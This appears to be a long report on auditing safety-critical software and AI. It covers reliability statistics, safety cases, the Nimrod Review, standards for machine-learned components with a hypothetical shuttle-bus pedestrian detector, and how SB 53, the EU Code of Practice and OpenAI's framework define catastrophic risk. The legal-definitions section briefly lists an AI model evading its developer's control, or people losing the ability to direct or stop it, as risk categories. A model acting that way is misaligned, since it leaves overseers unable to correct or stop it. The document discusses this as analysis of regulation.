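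Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Testing also cannot establish independence when failures are very rare. If versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not show a joint failure, although the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than independence would imply.

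Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run it at ten inputs a second, reaching the same target would take only 1.3 years of testing. They set this case aside because real-time control systems receive many inputs a second, but it explains why a protection function that rarely acts, such as the tank's, is much easier to test than a flight control system.

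### Littlewood and Strigini: what an observer can justifiably believe

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. They also assumed a constant rate. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, the probability that a program with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another t hours is

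t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about one chance in 1,000 of running a million. An observer who wants even odds that it will run a billion hours without failure must first watch it do so for a billion hours. A shorter test is enough only for someone already almost convinced that the program is that reliable, and that prior belief needs its own evidence.

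A developer's past successes are only weak evidence that the next program will be reliable enough. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all n of its previous uses, and we again start from ignorance, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves one chance in 12 that the next program will fall short. Even this estimate is generous, because it treats the new project as similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects. Proofs apply only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence would help, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

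They saw two alternatives. Regulators can decide on other grounds that software is good enough, as aviation regulators do, or engineers can design the plant so that no program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines took the second approach and assumed that safety-critical software has a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 demands. A tester could support a claim of that rate with the 30,000 demands calculated above. The tank's mechanical relief valve similarly means that its software doesn't have to be as reliable.

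Later authors often cited the 1993 paper for a universal limit of about this size. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed one, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers could recognise every wrong answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He expects this to be practical only in some cases, so standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who only follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk where quantification is possible.

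Some practitioners reject the statistics altogether. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) challenge the assumption of a constant failure rate with the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If the program started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The formula would then support a claim, at 95% confidence, of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours, but the program would fail the next day. The objection is sound for software that stores information between runs or depends on the date. It is weaker for a protection function that returns to the same starting state after every demand, which Ladkin considers suitable for statistical treatment if the other conditions hold. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption might be justified for a simple interlock that stores nothing.

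### Evidence from the process and from service

Auditors therefore rely mostly on evidence of process, such as the technique tables of IEC 61508 and the objectives of DO-178C. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that careful development is a reason to believe a program may contain no dangerous faults, but not a reason to believe one particular low failure rate over another. Linking techniques to a numerical band in a standard confuses evidence that a program has no dangerous faults with evidence for a particular failure rate.

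Service history comes closer to measurement, because a product with many users can accumulate far more operating hours than a laboratory could. For a continuous SIL 4 function, an informative annex to IEC 61508 gives 3 billion failure-free hours as enough for 95% confidence, whereas Ladkin's table gives 300 million for the same level. Both figures are three times the target average time between failures, but the annex uses the lowest failure rate in the SIL 4 band and Ladkin uses the highest. An auditor would have to know which rate a claim refers to.

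The statistics require similar conditions of use, which assessors already ask for, and also that someone detected every failure. Daniels and Tudor add that the software version and the hardware must be the same. Even small differences can matter. Ladkin describes a case in which a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Logs from places with good GPS reception would never have revealed the dependence.

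Ladkin also considers a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has a seemingly ample record of 100 million failure-free hours with it. Because an operating system retains information as it runs, the client would have to count the whole sequence of events between start-up and shutdown as a single input. Such a sequence almost never repeats, and the client can't show that future sequences will resemble past ones. Ladkin concludes that the statistical method is nearly infeasible here, yet the annex recommends it particularly for operating systems.

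### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers have begun to write them for their most capable models. Safety cases are one kind of assurance case, which *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes following an international standard. An assurance case has a top-level claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for the smallest. It also states the assumptions behind each step.

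For the tank, the top claim might be that it will rupture no more than once in 20,000 years. That would rest on smaller claims that overpressure occurs about once in ten years, that the hardware fails rarely enough, that the program opens the valve at 2.6 bar, and that the relief valve (if there is one) works independently. Plant records could support the claim about overpressure, and 6,000 simulated demands could support the one about the program. An assessor who doubts that the two valves are independent can see from the document which claims depend on that assumption.

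Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can check every document a prescriptive standard requires, while the argument for why those documents demonstrate safety stays implicit. The committee that wrote the standard presumably had an argument in mind, based on the systems it knew, and that argument can fail unnoticed when a new kind of system arrives. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) likewise calls for explicit claims of dependability, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

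Safety cases are harder to audit consistently. Two auditors would agree on whether each claim has evidence, but could easily disagree on whether the evidence is strong enough. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to keep an important role in safety cases because much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge.

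### Do the prescribed techniques work?

Critics of safety integrity levels have long complained that nobody has shown how much a prescribed technique lowers the failure rate. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, traces the choice of techniques for each level to value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim. A developer can follow all of them carefully and still miss the level, and if the software did reach it, nobody could prove so. John McDermid, a software safety researcher at the University of York, put the complaint into the title of a 2001 paper, *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*

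Littlewood and Strigini found little improvement by 2011. They called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what building software to a particular SIL shows about its dependability. Engineers were not recording how often a property they had "proved" turned out to be false. Adler and Klaes add that the standards don't state how effective their software measures are supposed to be, so someone who proposes a substitute has no figure to match. Olwen (2020), writing to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Ladkin's complaint that the tables' approach is "check-boxy" because it checks whether a developer used formal methods but not how or for what purpose.

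Engineers do have figures for the number of defects. Ladkin (2005) reports that he, McDermid and two other specialists agreed in 2004 that good current practice leaves less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. A defect count can't be converted into a failure rate, because defects differ greatly in how often they cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

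Practitioners reply by pointing to the safety record. Daniels and Tudor report that about 27,000 commercial jets were in service and that, in nearly 30 years, no loss of an airliner in passenger service had been attributed to DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements. That claim, which comes from an earlier paper by Daniels, covers only failures to implement requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software correctly implemented dangerous requirements. The record is therefore good evidence that the DO-178B objectives produce programs that match their requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are safe.

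Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, estimated from public sources that a sample of SIL 4 railway signalling equipment had run for 710 million hours. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of such equipment, but to be cautious he assumed one, which gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. Under the formula for failure-free testing, there is only 63% confidence that the true rate is no higher than this, and the 95% upper limit is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁹. Both figures are within the SIL 4 band, but the band applies to dangerous failures, most of which probably cause no accident. Short had first-hand accounts of two or three unsafe failures, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service, and found almost no published data on others.

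The total hours are also a rough estimate, because Short relied largely on manufacturers' data sheets and assumed that installations grew steadily. The true total is probably higher, since he left out many systems for lack of data. The result makes it hard to argue that the SIL 4 practices achieve nothing. But it can't show which of them matter, because the same railways also benefit from cautious designs and experienced staff, and Short had no comparable group of systems built without those practices.

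Experiments could show which techniques work better. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial in which a Warwick University group planted 48 errors in requirements and designs for car software. One person searched by manual review and two others used different software tools. All three found every planted error. A tool based on formal methods was 60 to 80% faster and also found an error that nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes that tool, and the trial measured error detection, not failures in service. But it did compare techniques on the same task.

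### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

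The aircraft had a recent safety case, which BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and an independent adviser, QinetiQ, had worked on between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave considered it the best chance to find the danger before the accident. BAE Systems presented its part as complete although it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ gave its support without properly checking the work. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

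An auditor who checked only that the Nimrod had a safety case, a list of hazards and an independent adviser would have found all three. A stricter clause could forbid anyone to sign a safety case while a hazard remains open or unclassified. Two auditors would agree on whether a developer had met that clause, and it would have stopped the Nimrod's safety case from going through as it did. It would not have helped with a hazard that someone had closed for a bad reason. To find those, an assessor has to pick individual hazards and follow the argument for each back to the aircraft. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety.

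### What a standard needs in place of a failure rate

Aviation and railway auditors have worked for decades without a measured failure probability for software, so a standard for AI models does not need one to be auditable. There must still be some reason to believe that the practices it prescribes work, such as a long service record, experiments with planted faults, or an explicit argument that outsiders can challenge.

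A new standard has no service record, so its first edition would have to rely on experiments and argument, and its claims should be modest. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators can set less stringent requirements at the start of a system's life and openly treat the remaining risk as a political decision. The standard could also require developers to record each time a prescribed safeguard failed and report it to a common body. An auditor could easily check that requirement, and the committee could use the reports as evidence when deciding which practices to keep in the next edition.

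## How safety standards treat machine-learned components

Engineers normally train a neural network to recognise pedestrians from a vehicle, because hand-written rules do the job badly. If the vehicle's safety depends on that network, they have to apply standards designed for software that people write by hand.

### The AI entry in IEC 61508

IEC 61508-3, which covers software, has one row on artificial intelligence in its table of architecture techniques and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, list the properties that, according to the standard, AI may make harder to achieve: software should be correct with respect to its safety requirements, free from intrinsic design faults, simple enough to understand, predictable, and possible to verify and test.

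Sovrano and Masetti conclude that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in much critical infrastructure. They consider the related standards for railways, process plants and machinery just as strict. ISO 26262 is an exception, in their view, only because it doesn't mention AI.

Their reading may be too broad. The row's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it sits between graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, which are both ways for a running system to cope with a fault. The committee probably meant software that repairs faults during operation, not a network that recognises people. Even for fault correction, "not recommended" only requires the developer to justify the choice. The row is under review for the next edition, but its properties are a good list of what an assessor would find missing in a trained network.

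### What changes when nobody writes the function

In the tank's program, an assessor could trace the requirement to open the valve at 2.6 bar to a line of code, but a pedestrian detector has no such line. Engineers choose the network's structure, collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the marks.

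ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, describes learned functions as driven less by a specification and more by observation of data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition, explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so assessors have no individual statements to trace and engineers can't add one safeguard at a time. For example, if a detector misses children and engineers add images of them, retraining may change how well it detects adults.

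Tests based on program structure are also much less useful for machine-learned components. An assessor learns little from modified condition/decision coverage of a neural network, because the network typically has no branching statements. A few images could therefore exercise all of the code without showing whether the network recognises pedestrians.

When a neural network misses a pedestrian, the failure is still systematic, because a trained network will normally make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image. But the misses look random from outside because nobody can find and correct the faulty parameter, and the network keeps receiving new images. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband and Schäbe argue that an AI component therefore has a failure probability, and that designers must reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for it.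 IEC 61508 has no such allowance for software. Braband and Schäbe add that testers can't simply count errors, because some matter more than others. For example, mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow is more dangerous than mistaking one for a cyclist, which may be harmless.

The misclassification probabilities would be high by the standards of functional safety. Adler and Klaes put typical rates between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers apply many state-of-the-practice measures. A SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

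### The scheme in TR 5469

TR 5469 covers the use of AI inside a safety function, the use of a conventional safety function to protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design a safety function. The report sorts each use by technology class and usage level.

Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, they know of no sufficient methods. One product can contain technologies from several classes. The libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are ordinary code and can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

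The usage level depends on what the AI does. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses camera faults |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that tunes the braking function |
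| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | A tool that helps design the diagnosis |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids crowds, so the emergency brakes act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated entertainment system |

Under TR 5469, existing standards are enough for Class I at every level. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C, and TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III at those levels. At level D the class doesn't matter, because separation from the AI protects the safety function whatever the AI does. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may continue learning while in use.

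Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) claims it for a system that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and informs the operators. An independent emergency shutdown, built with a conventional safety controller, provides the safety function. An assessor could still argue for level C, although the separation looks sound. If operators act on the predictions, the shutdown may be needed more or less often, and a change in the demand on a safety system is the report's example of level C. At that level the developer could no longer update the model online.

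Assessors could also disagree about the class. In a worked example, TR 5469 places a camera-based detector for cars at level A1 and in Class II, on the grounds that suitable methods exist, but it sets no minimum for how well those methods must work. Given the same evidence, one assessor could put the network in Class II and let the project continue, while another could put it in Class III and stop the project.

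Nobody can fail an audit against TR 5469, because an ISO technical report is informative and contains no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, can contain requirements because it is a technical specification. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The committee then had to address the comments and get a final draft approved, so Part 3 was probably still unfinished in December 2026.

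### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it is of little help if a car's network doesn't recognise a person in a wheelchair because it learned mostly from images of people on foot. In that case, the camera and computer are working, and the network is doing what its training produced.

ISO 21448 (2022), the car industry's standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough. According to Adler and Klaes, the industry developed the preliminary version to deal with performance limits and insufficient awareness of the surroundings. That version covered driver assistance at low levels of automation and included a warning that higher levels might need additional measures. The 2022 edition also covers higher levels.

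Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the function, such as a low sun or an unusual posture. They classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. For a known hazardous scenario, they can improve the detector or restrict its use, for example by barring it from operating at night. They can only search for unknown ones, through simulation and driving on real roads, until they have good reason to think that few remain. An auditor can check how the manufacturer dealt with each known scenario, but can only judge whether the search for unknown ones was thorough.

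ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It has developers specify, design, verify and maintain datasets, much as older standards have them do for software. It also calls for an assurance argument like those in safety cases.

### A pedestrian detector on a shuttle bus

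A hypothetical driverless shuttle bus runs on a fixed route through a business park. Its manufacturer claims it is safe on this route in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 20 km/h. These stated conditions are the bus's operational design domain, which excludes fog and snow. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images. The bus slows down when someone is near the kerb and stops when someone is in its lane.

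A conventional monitor, made up of a laser scanner and a short hand-written program, runs alongside the network and applies the brakes if any object is in the lane within 10 metres. At 20 km/h the bus travels 2.8 metres during a half-second delay and another 5.1 metres while braking at 3 m/s², so it stops in about 8 metres, with 2 metres to spare. The program doesn't need to distinguish pedestrians from other objects, so its requirement can be stated in one sentence and engineers can test it by ordinary methods.

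Suppose that the manufacturer may allow the bus to miss at most one in 100,000 people who are already in the lane ahead. If the monitor fails in one encounter out of 1,000, and independently of the network, the network may miss one person in 100, because

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

By the formula for failure-free testing, about 300 encounters without a miss would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the network misses at most one in 100. Without the monitor, the limit would be one in 100,000, and the network would need about 300,000 encounters without a miss. The encounters must be independent and typical of the route, so 300 frames from one video would not qualify. A rate of one in 100 is within the range that Adler and Klaes consider typical for trained classifiers, but one in 100,000 is far outside it. The monitor's figure covers its hardware but not its program.

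The multiplication also depends on the operational design domain. A low sun may dazzle the camera without affecting the laser scanner, but dense fog could blind both. Their failures are independent enough only if the bus stops running in fog, so something has to detect the fog.

If the monitor could meet the target alone, the manufacturer could take the network out of the safety function and move it from level A1 to level C. TR 5469 mentions this kind of redesign for cases where engineers can't test the AI reliably. The monitor alone would not be enough on this bus, because it can't prevent a collision at full speed with a person who steps off the kerb 5 metres ahead. The network has to detect that person earlier.

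A monitor that reacted to everything near the kerb would be safer but would stop the bus constantly. TR 5469 warns that overly tight limits make the AI component behave like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI. The manufacturer could instead lower the speed to 8 km/h beside the bus stops. At that speed, the bus would need only about 2 metres to stop.

### Turning the hazard analysis into data requirements

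The network's training and test images need a specification too. TR 5469 proposes four criteria for them. Every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis must have corresponding data. The test data must cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, in sufficient number and diversity. The network's results must stay stable when an image changes in ways a person would consider unimportant.

For the shuttle, the analysis might list four kinds of pedestrian (an adult, a child, a wheelchair user and someone pushing a bicycle), three kinds of light, three degrees of concealment behind parked cars, and two kinds of weather. That makes 72 combinations. An annex to TR 5469 suggests pairwise coverage for applications with intermediate requirements, meaning that any two conditions from different lists must occur together at least once. Twelve well-chosen combinations are enough. An auditor could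 compare the list with the dataset in an afternoon, although a problem that appears only when three conditions coincide might be missed.

The labels also need checking, since a network trained on wrong labels will learn the mistakes. In one of the report's examples, two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10%. An auditor can easily confirm that this happened and see how often the labellers disagreed.

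| Item | What an auditor can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Written limits on route, light, weather and speed, and tests showing that the bus stops outside them | Whether the limits omit a condition that matters |
| Data | Images for each listed scenario and pair of conditions, a separate test set, and label checks | Whether the list of scenarios is complete |
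| Network | The number of independent encounters, the misses and the confidence level | Which errors are dangerous |
| Monitor | Requirements, tests and development records under existing standards | Whether one cause could disable both the monitor and the network |

The left-hand checks are as definite as many in conventional functional safety, but completeness is harder to check. Adler and Klaes recommend attaching measurable indicators to the assumptions in an assurance case and monitoring them after the product enters service, as the American standard UL 4600 does for autonomous products. The shuttle's manufacturer might assume that someone steps out from behind a parked car at most once a day. If the logs record five such events a day, it has to revise the argument. An auditor can check that the indicators exist and that someone acts on them.

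Adler and Klaes preferred a flexible argument to tables of AI techniques for each safety integrity level, and in 2022 they thought the draft of TR 5469 was moving towards fixed rules. The published version is more flexible than they expected, because developers derive acceptance criteria for each application and place them in an overall argument. This suits the variety of learned systems, but an auditor has to assess the criteria as well as the results. At a workshop Adler and Klaes held, experts found no objective conditions for accepting such an argument.

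### The known function and setting

The monitor's one-sentence requirement and the 72 combinations depend on the manufacturer knowing what the bus does and where it drives. If a buyer moved the bus to a city centre at night, the manufacturer would have to redo the hazard analysis, collect new images, repeat the encounters and recalculate the stopping distances.

These documents all depend on knowing what the AI will be used for. Under TR 5469, engineers can't assign a usage level until they know which safety function the AI belongs to or might affect, and a vague specification makes it harder even to define a tolerable level of safety. ISO 21448 requires a defined intended function so that the vehicle's behaviour can be compared with it, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to AI in road vehicles. A general-purpose model has no stated domain, so its developer would have trouble filling in even the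 first row of the shuttle's table.

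## How catastrophic-risk categories are defined

Because a general-purpose model has no stated domain, lawmakers and developers start from the disaster they want to prevent. They can define a category by the size of the harm, by how it happens, or by what a model must be able to do before the harm becomes possible. For a biological attack, they might use a toll of 50 deaths, the release of a pathogen, or a model's ability to guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

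American state laws define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the pathway to it, the EU's Code of Practice lists pathways, and developers' own frameworks set capability thresholds. Although an auditor can count deaths only after an attack, testers can examine a model's capabilities before its release.

### Size of harm in three American laws

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. That harm is either death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

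- It gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in "substantially similar form" outside AI models of this kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

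New York's RAISE Act uses the same numbers and almost the same words (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). So does the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in the signed law "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027.

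New York's original bill instead covered "critical harm", defined as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, a test that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as narrower than California's. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended it to match California's law, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that "catastrophic risk" replaced "critical harm".

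The new definition, which uses "materially contribute", may not be more specific than the old one, which used "probable". If "probable" means more likely than not, an auditor could compare an estimate with 50%, but almost no model would reach that level, so the old definition would have covered very little. "Materially contribute" covers much more but gives auditors no number to compare an estimate with.

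How the limits of 50 people and $1 billion apply depends on what counts as one incident. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent releases a program that spreads to 300 companies over two months and destroys $4 million worth of data at each. The total damage of $1.2 billion exceeds the limit if this is one incident, but not if each company counts as a separate incident. The law counts intangible property, which probably includes the data, but it is less clear whether sales lost during repairs are a loss of property. A standard could settle both questions with counting rules, for instance by treating all damage from one release of a program as one incident.

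The word "material" is a bigger problem because SB 53 gives no tolerable frequency like the one the pressure tank's owner started from. A developer and an auditor could agree that a model has one chance in 10,000 of contributing to an attack with more than 50 casualties next year, but disagree on whether that risk is material. Neither could point to a clause that proves the other wrong.

Even specialists can change the definition when they summarise it. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the threshold as "50 or more" people, although the law requires more than 50. It also lists large-scale harm, weapons assistance, unsupervised crime and evasion of control as four alternatives. On that reading, a risk that a model would briefly escape its user's control without hurting anyone could be catastrophic. Under the law, the escape counts only if it could be part of an incident that kills or seriously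 injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion worth of property.

California's legislators were more exact about which models and companies the law covers. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and aim for ones that outsiders can verify, but it does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk." Each large developer must publish how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. An auditor would therefore compare a model with thresholds that the developer chose, and the figure of 50 people would matter only if the auditor also asked whether those thresholds were low enough.

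### Pathways in the EU's definition and Code

The EU has no minimum number of deaths. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk by three conditions:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
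- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on the model.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard changes as better models are released. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might qualify in the year of its release but no longer qualify three years later, even though its help would be just as dangerous. An auditor would need to know which models were the most advanced on the date of the audit, and on which tests.

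The Act also presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, since by some estimates hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. The number of operations is easy to check, but it is becoming a less reliable indicator of which models are unusually capable.

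A company that signs the Code must first compile its own list of systemic risks, drawing on five broad types of risk, with examples that range from major accidents to animal welfare. It must also assess the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4, whether or not they are on its list.

| Specified systemic risk | Pathway | Wording that needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | The model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" |
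| Loss of control | People can no longer dependably direct, change or stop the model | "reliably" |
| Cyber offence | The model enables major attacks, including on critical infrastructure | "large-scale sophisticated" |
| Harmful manipulation | The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | "strategic distortion" |

An auditor can easily confirm that a company assessed all four. The company's own list is harder to audit because nobody can prove that it is complete.

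The Code covers more than the definition in the three American state laws, which has no category for manipulation and treats hacking more narrowly. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malware and then directs the attack itself. The Code covers this because the model enabled the attack. SB 53 counts expert-level help with weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision, so help to a human hacker doesn't appear to count. A developer could therefore assess the same model under both texts and correctly reach different answers about cyberattacks.

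### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023. The company rewrote it in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now has three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk and would decide only whether a model reaches "high" or "critical". An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the thresholds for High:

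- **Biological and chemical:** the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known threats. The comparison is with what they could do using the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field.
- **Cybersecurity:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. One way to qualify is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".
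- **AI self-improvement:** the model helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

Testers can at least try to check each of these before release, which they can't do with a number of deaths. This is partly because OpenAI, as it explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring risks to be measurable makes the categories easier to audit, but it could also exclude a severe risk that nobody yet knows how to measure.

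OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Sixteen months later, its tracked categories no longer included persuasion, autonomy, or nuclear and radiological threats. Three months after that, the EU published its Code, which requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its choice, but there is little agreement on which risks belong on the list. If a standard relied on each developer's own categories, an auditor could find that two companies with similar models both conform, even though only one had assessed persuasion.

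A capability threshold also has to allow for uncertain results. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a model under development. To make such a result usable in an audit, a standard would have to state whether the company must act as though the model had reached the threshold.

### Biological weapons, phrase by phrase

SB 53, the Code and OpenAI's framework all have a category for biological weapons, so their wording can be compared directly. In the table, "observable" means two auditors could see or count the thing in question. "Estimable" means a test or calculation could produce a figure with a margin of error. "Judgement" means someone has to decide how much is enough.

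| Text | Phrase | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" | Judgement | The law gives no probability |
| SB 53 | "materially contribute" | Judgement | The model's effect is estimable, but not how much of it is material |
| SB 53 | "more than 50 people" | Observable after an attack, estimable before | Forecasts depend on the pathogen, the place and the response |
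| SB 53 | "expert-level assistance" | Estimable | Specialists could grade the model's answers against those of human experts |
| SB 53 | "substantially similar form" | Judgement | A search can find a published source, but not how similar is similar enough |
| Code | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | Judgement | A lower barrier is estimable, but not a significant one |
| Code | "malicious actors" | Judgement | They could be a lone student or a state laboratory |
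| Code | "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" | Observable | An auditor can check that the assessment covers each stage |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Judgement | The difference the model makes is estimable, but not how much is meaningful |
| OpenAI | "tools available in 2021" | Observable | Records show what existed, though testers must recreate those conditions |
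| OpenAI | "basic relevant technical background" | Observable once someone lists the qualifications | Without a list, a chemistry graduate may or may not be a novice in biology |
| OpenAI | "known biological or chemical threats" | Observable once someone lists the threats | An auditor could compare the tests with the list |

The words "materially", "significantly" and "meaningful" could each be replaced by a number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one novice in 1,000 can complete a demanding set of laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, and that one in 100 can do so with the model's help. One auditor calls the change significant because the success rate has risen tenfold. Another disagrees because 99 novices out of 100 still fail. More accurate testing wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both auditors accept the figures. A clause could settle it by stating, for example,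 that a threefold increase in the success rate is significant whatever the starting level.

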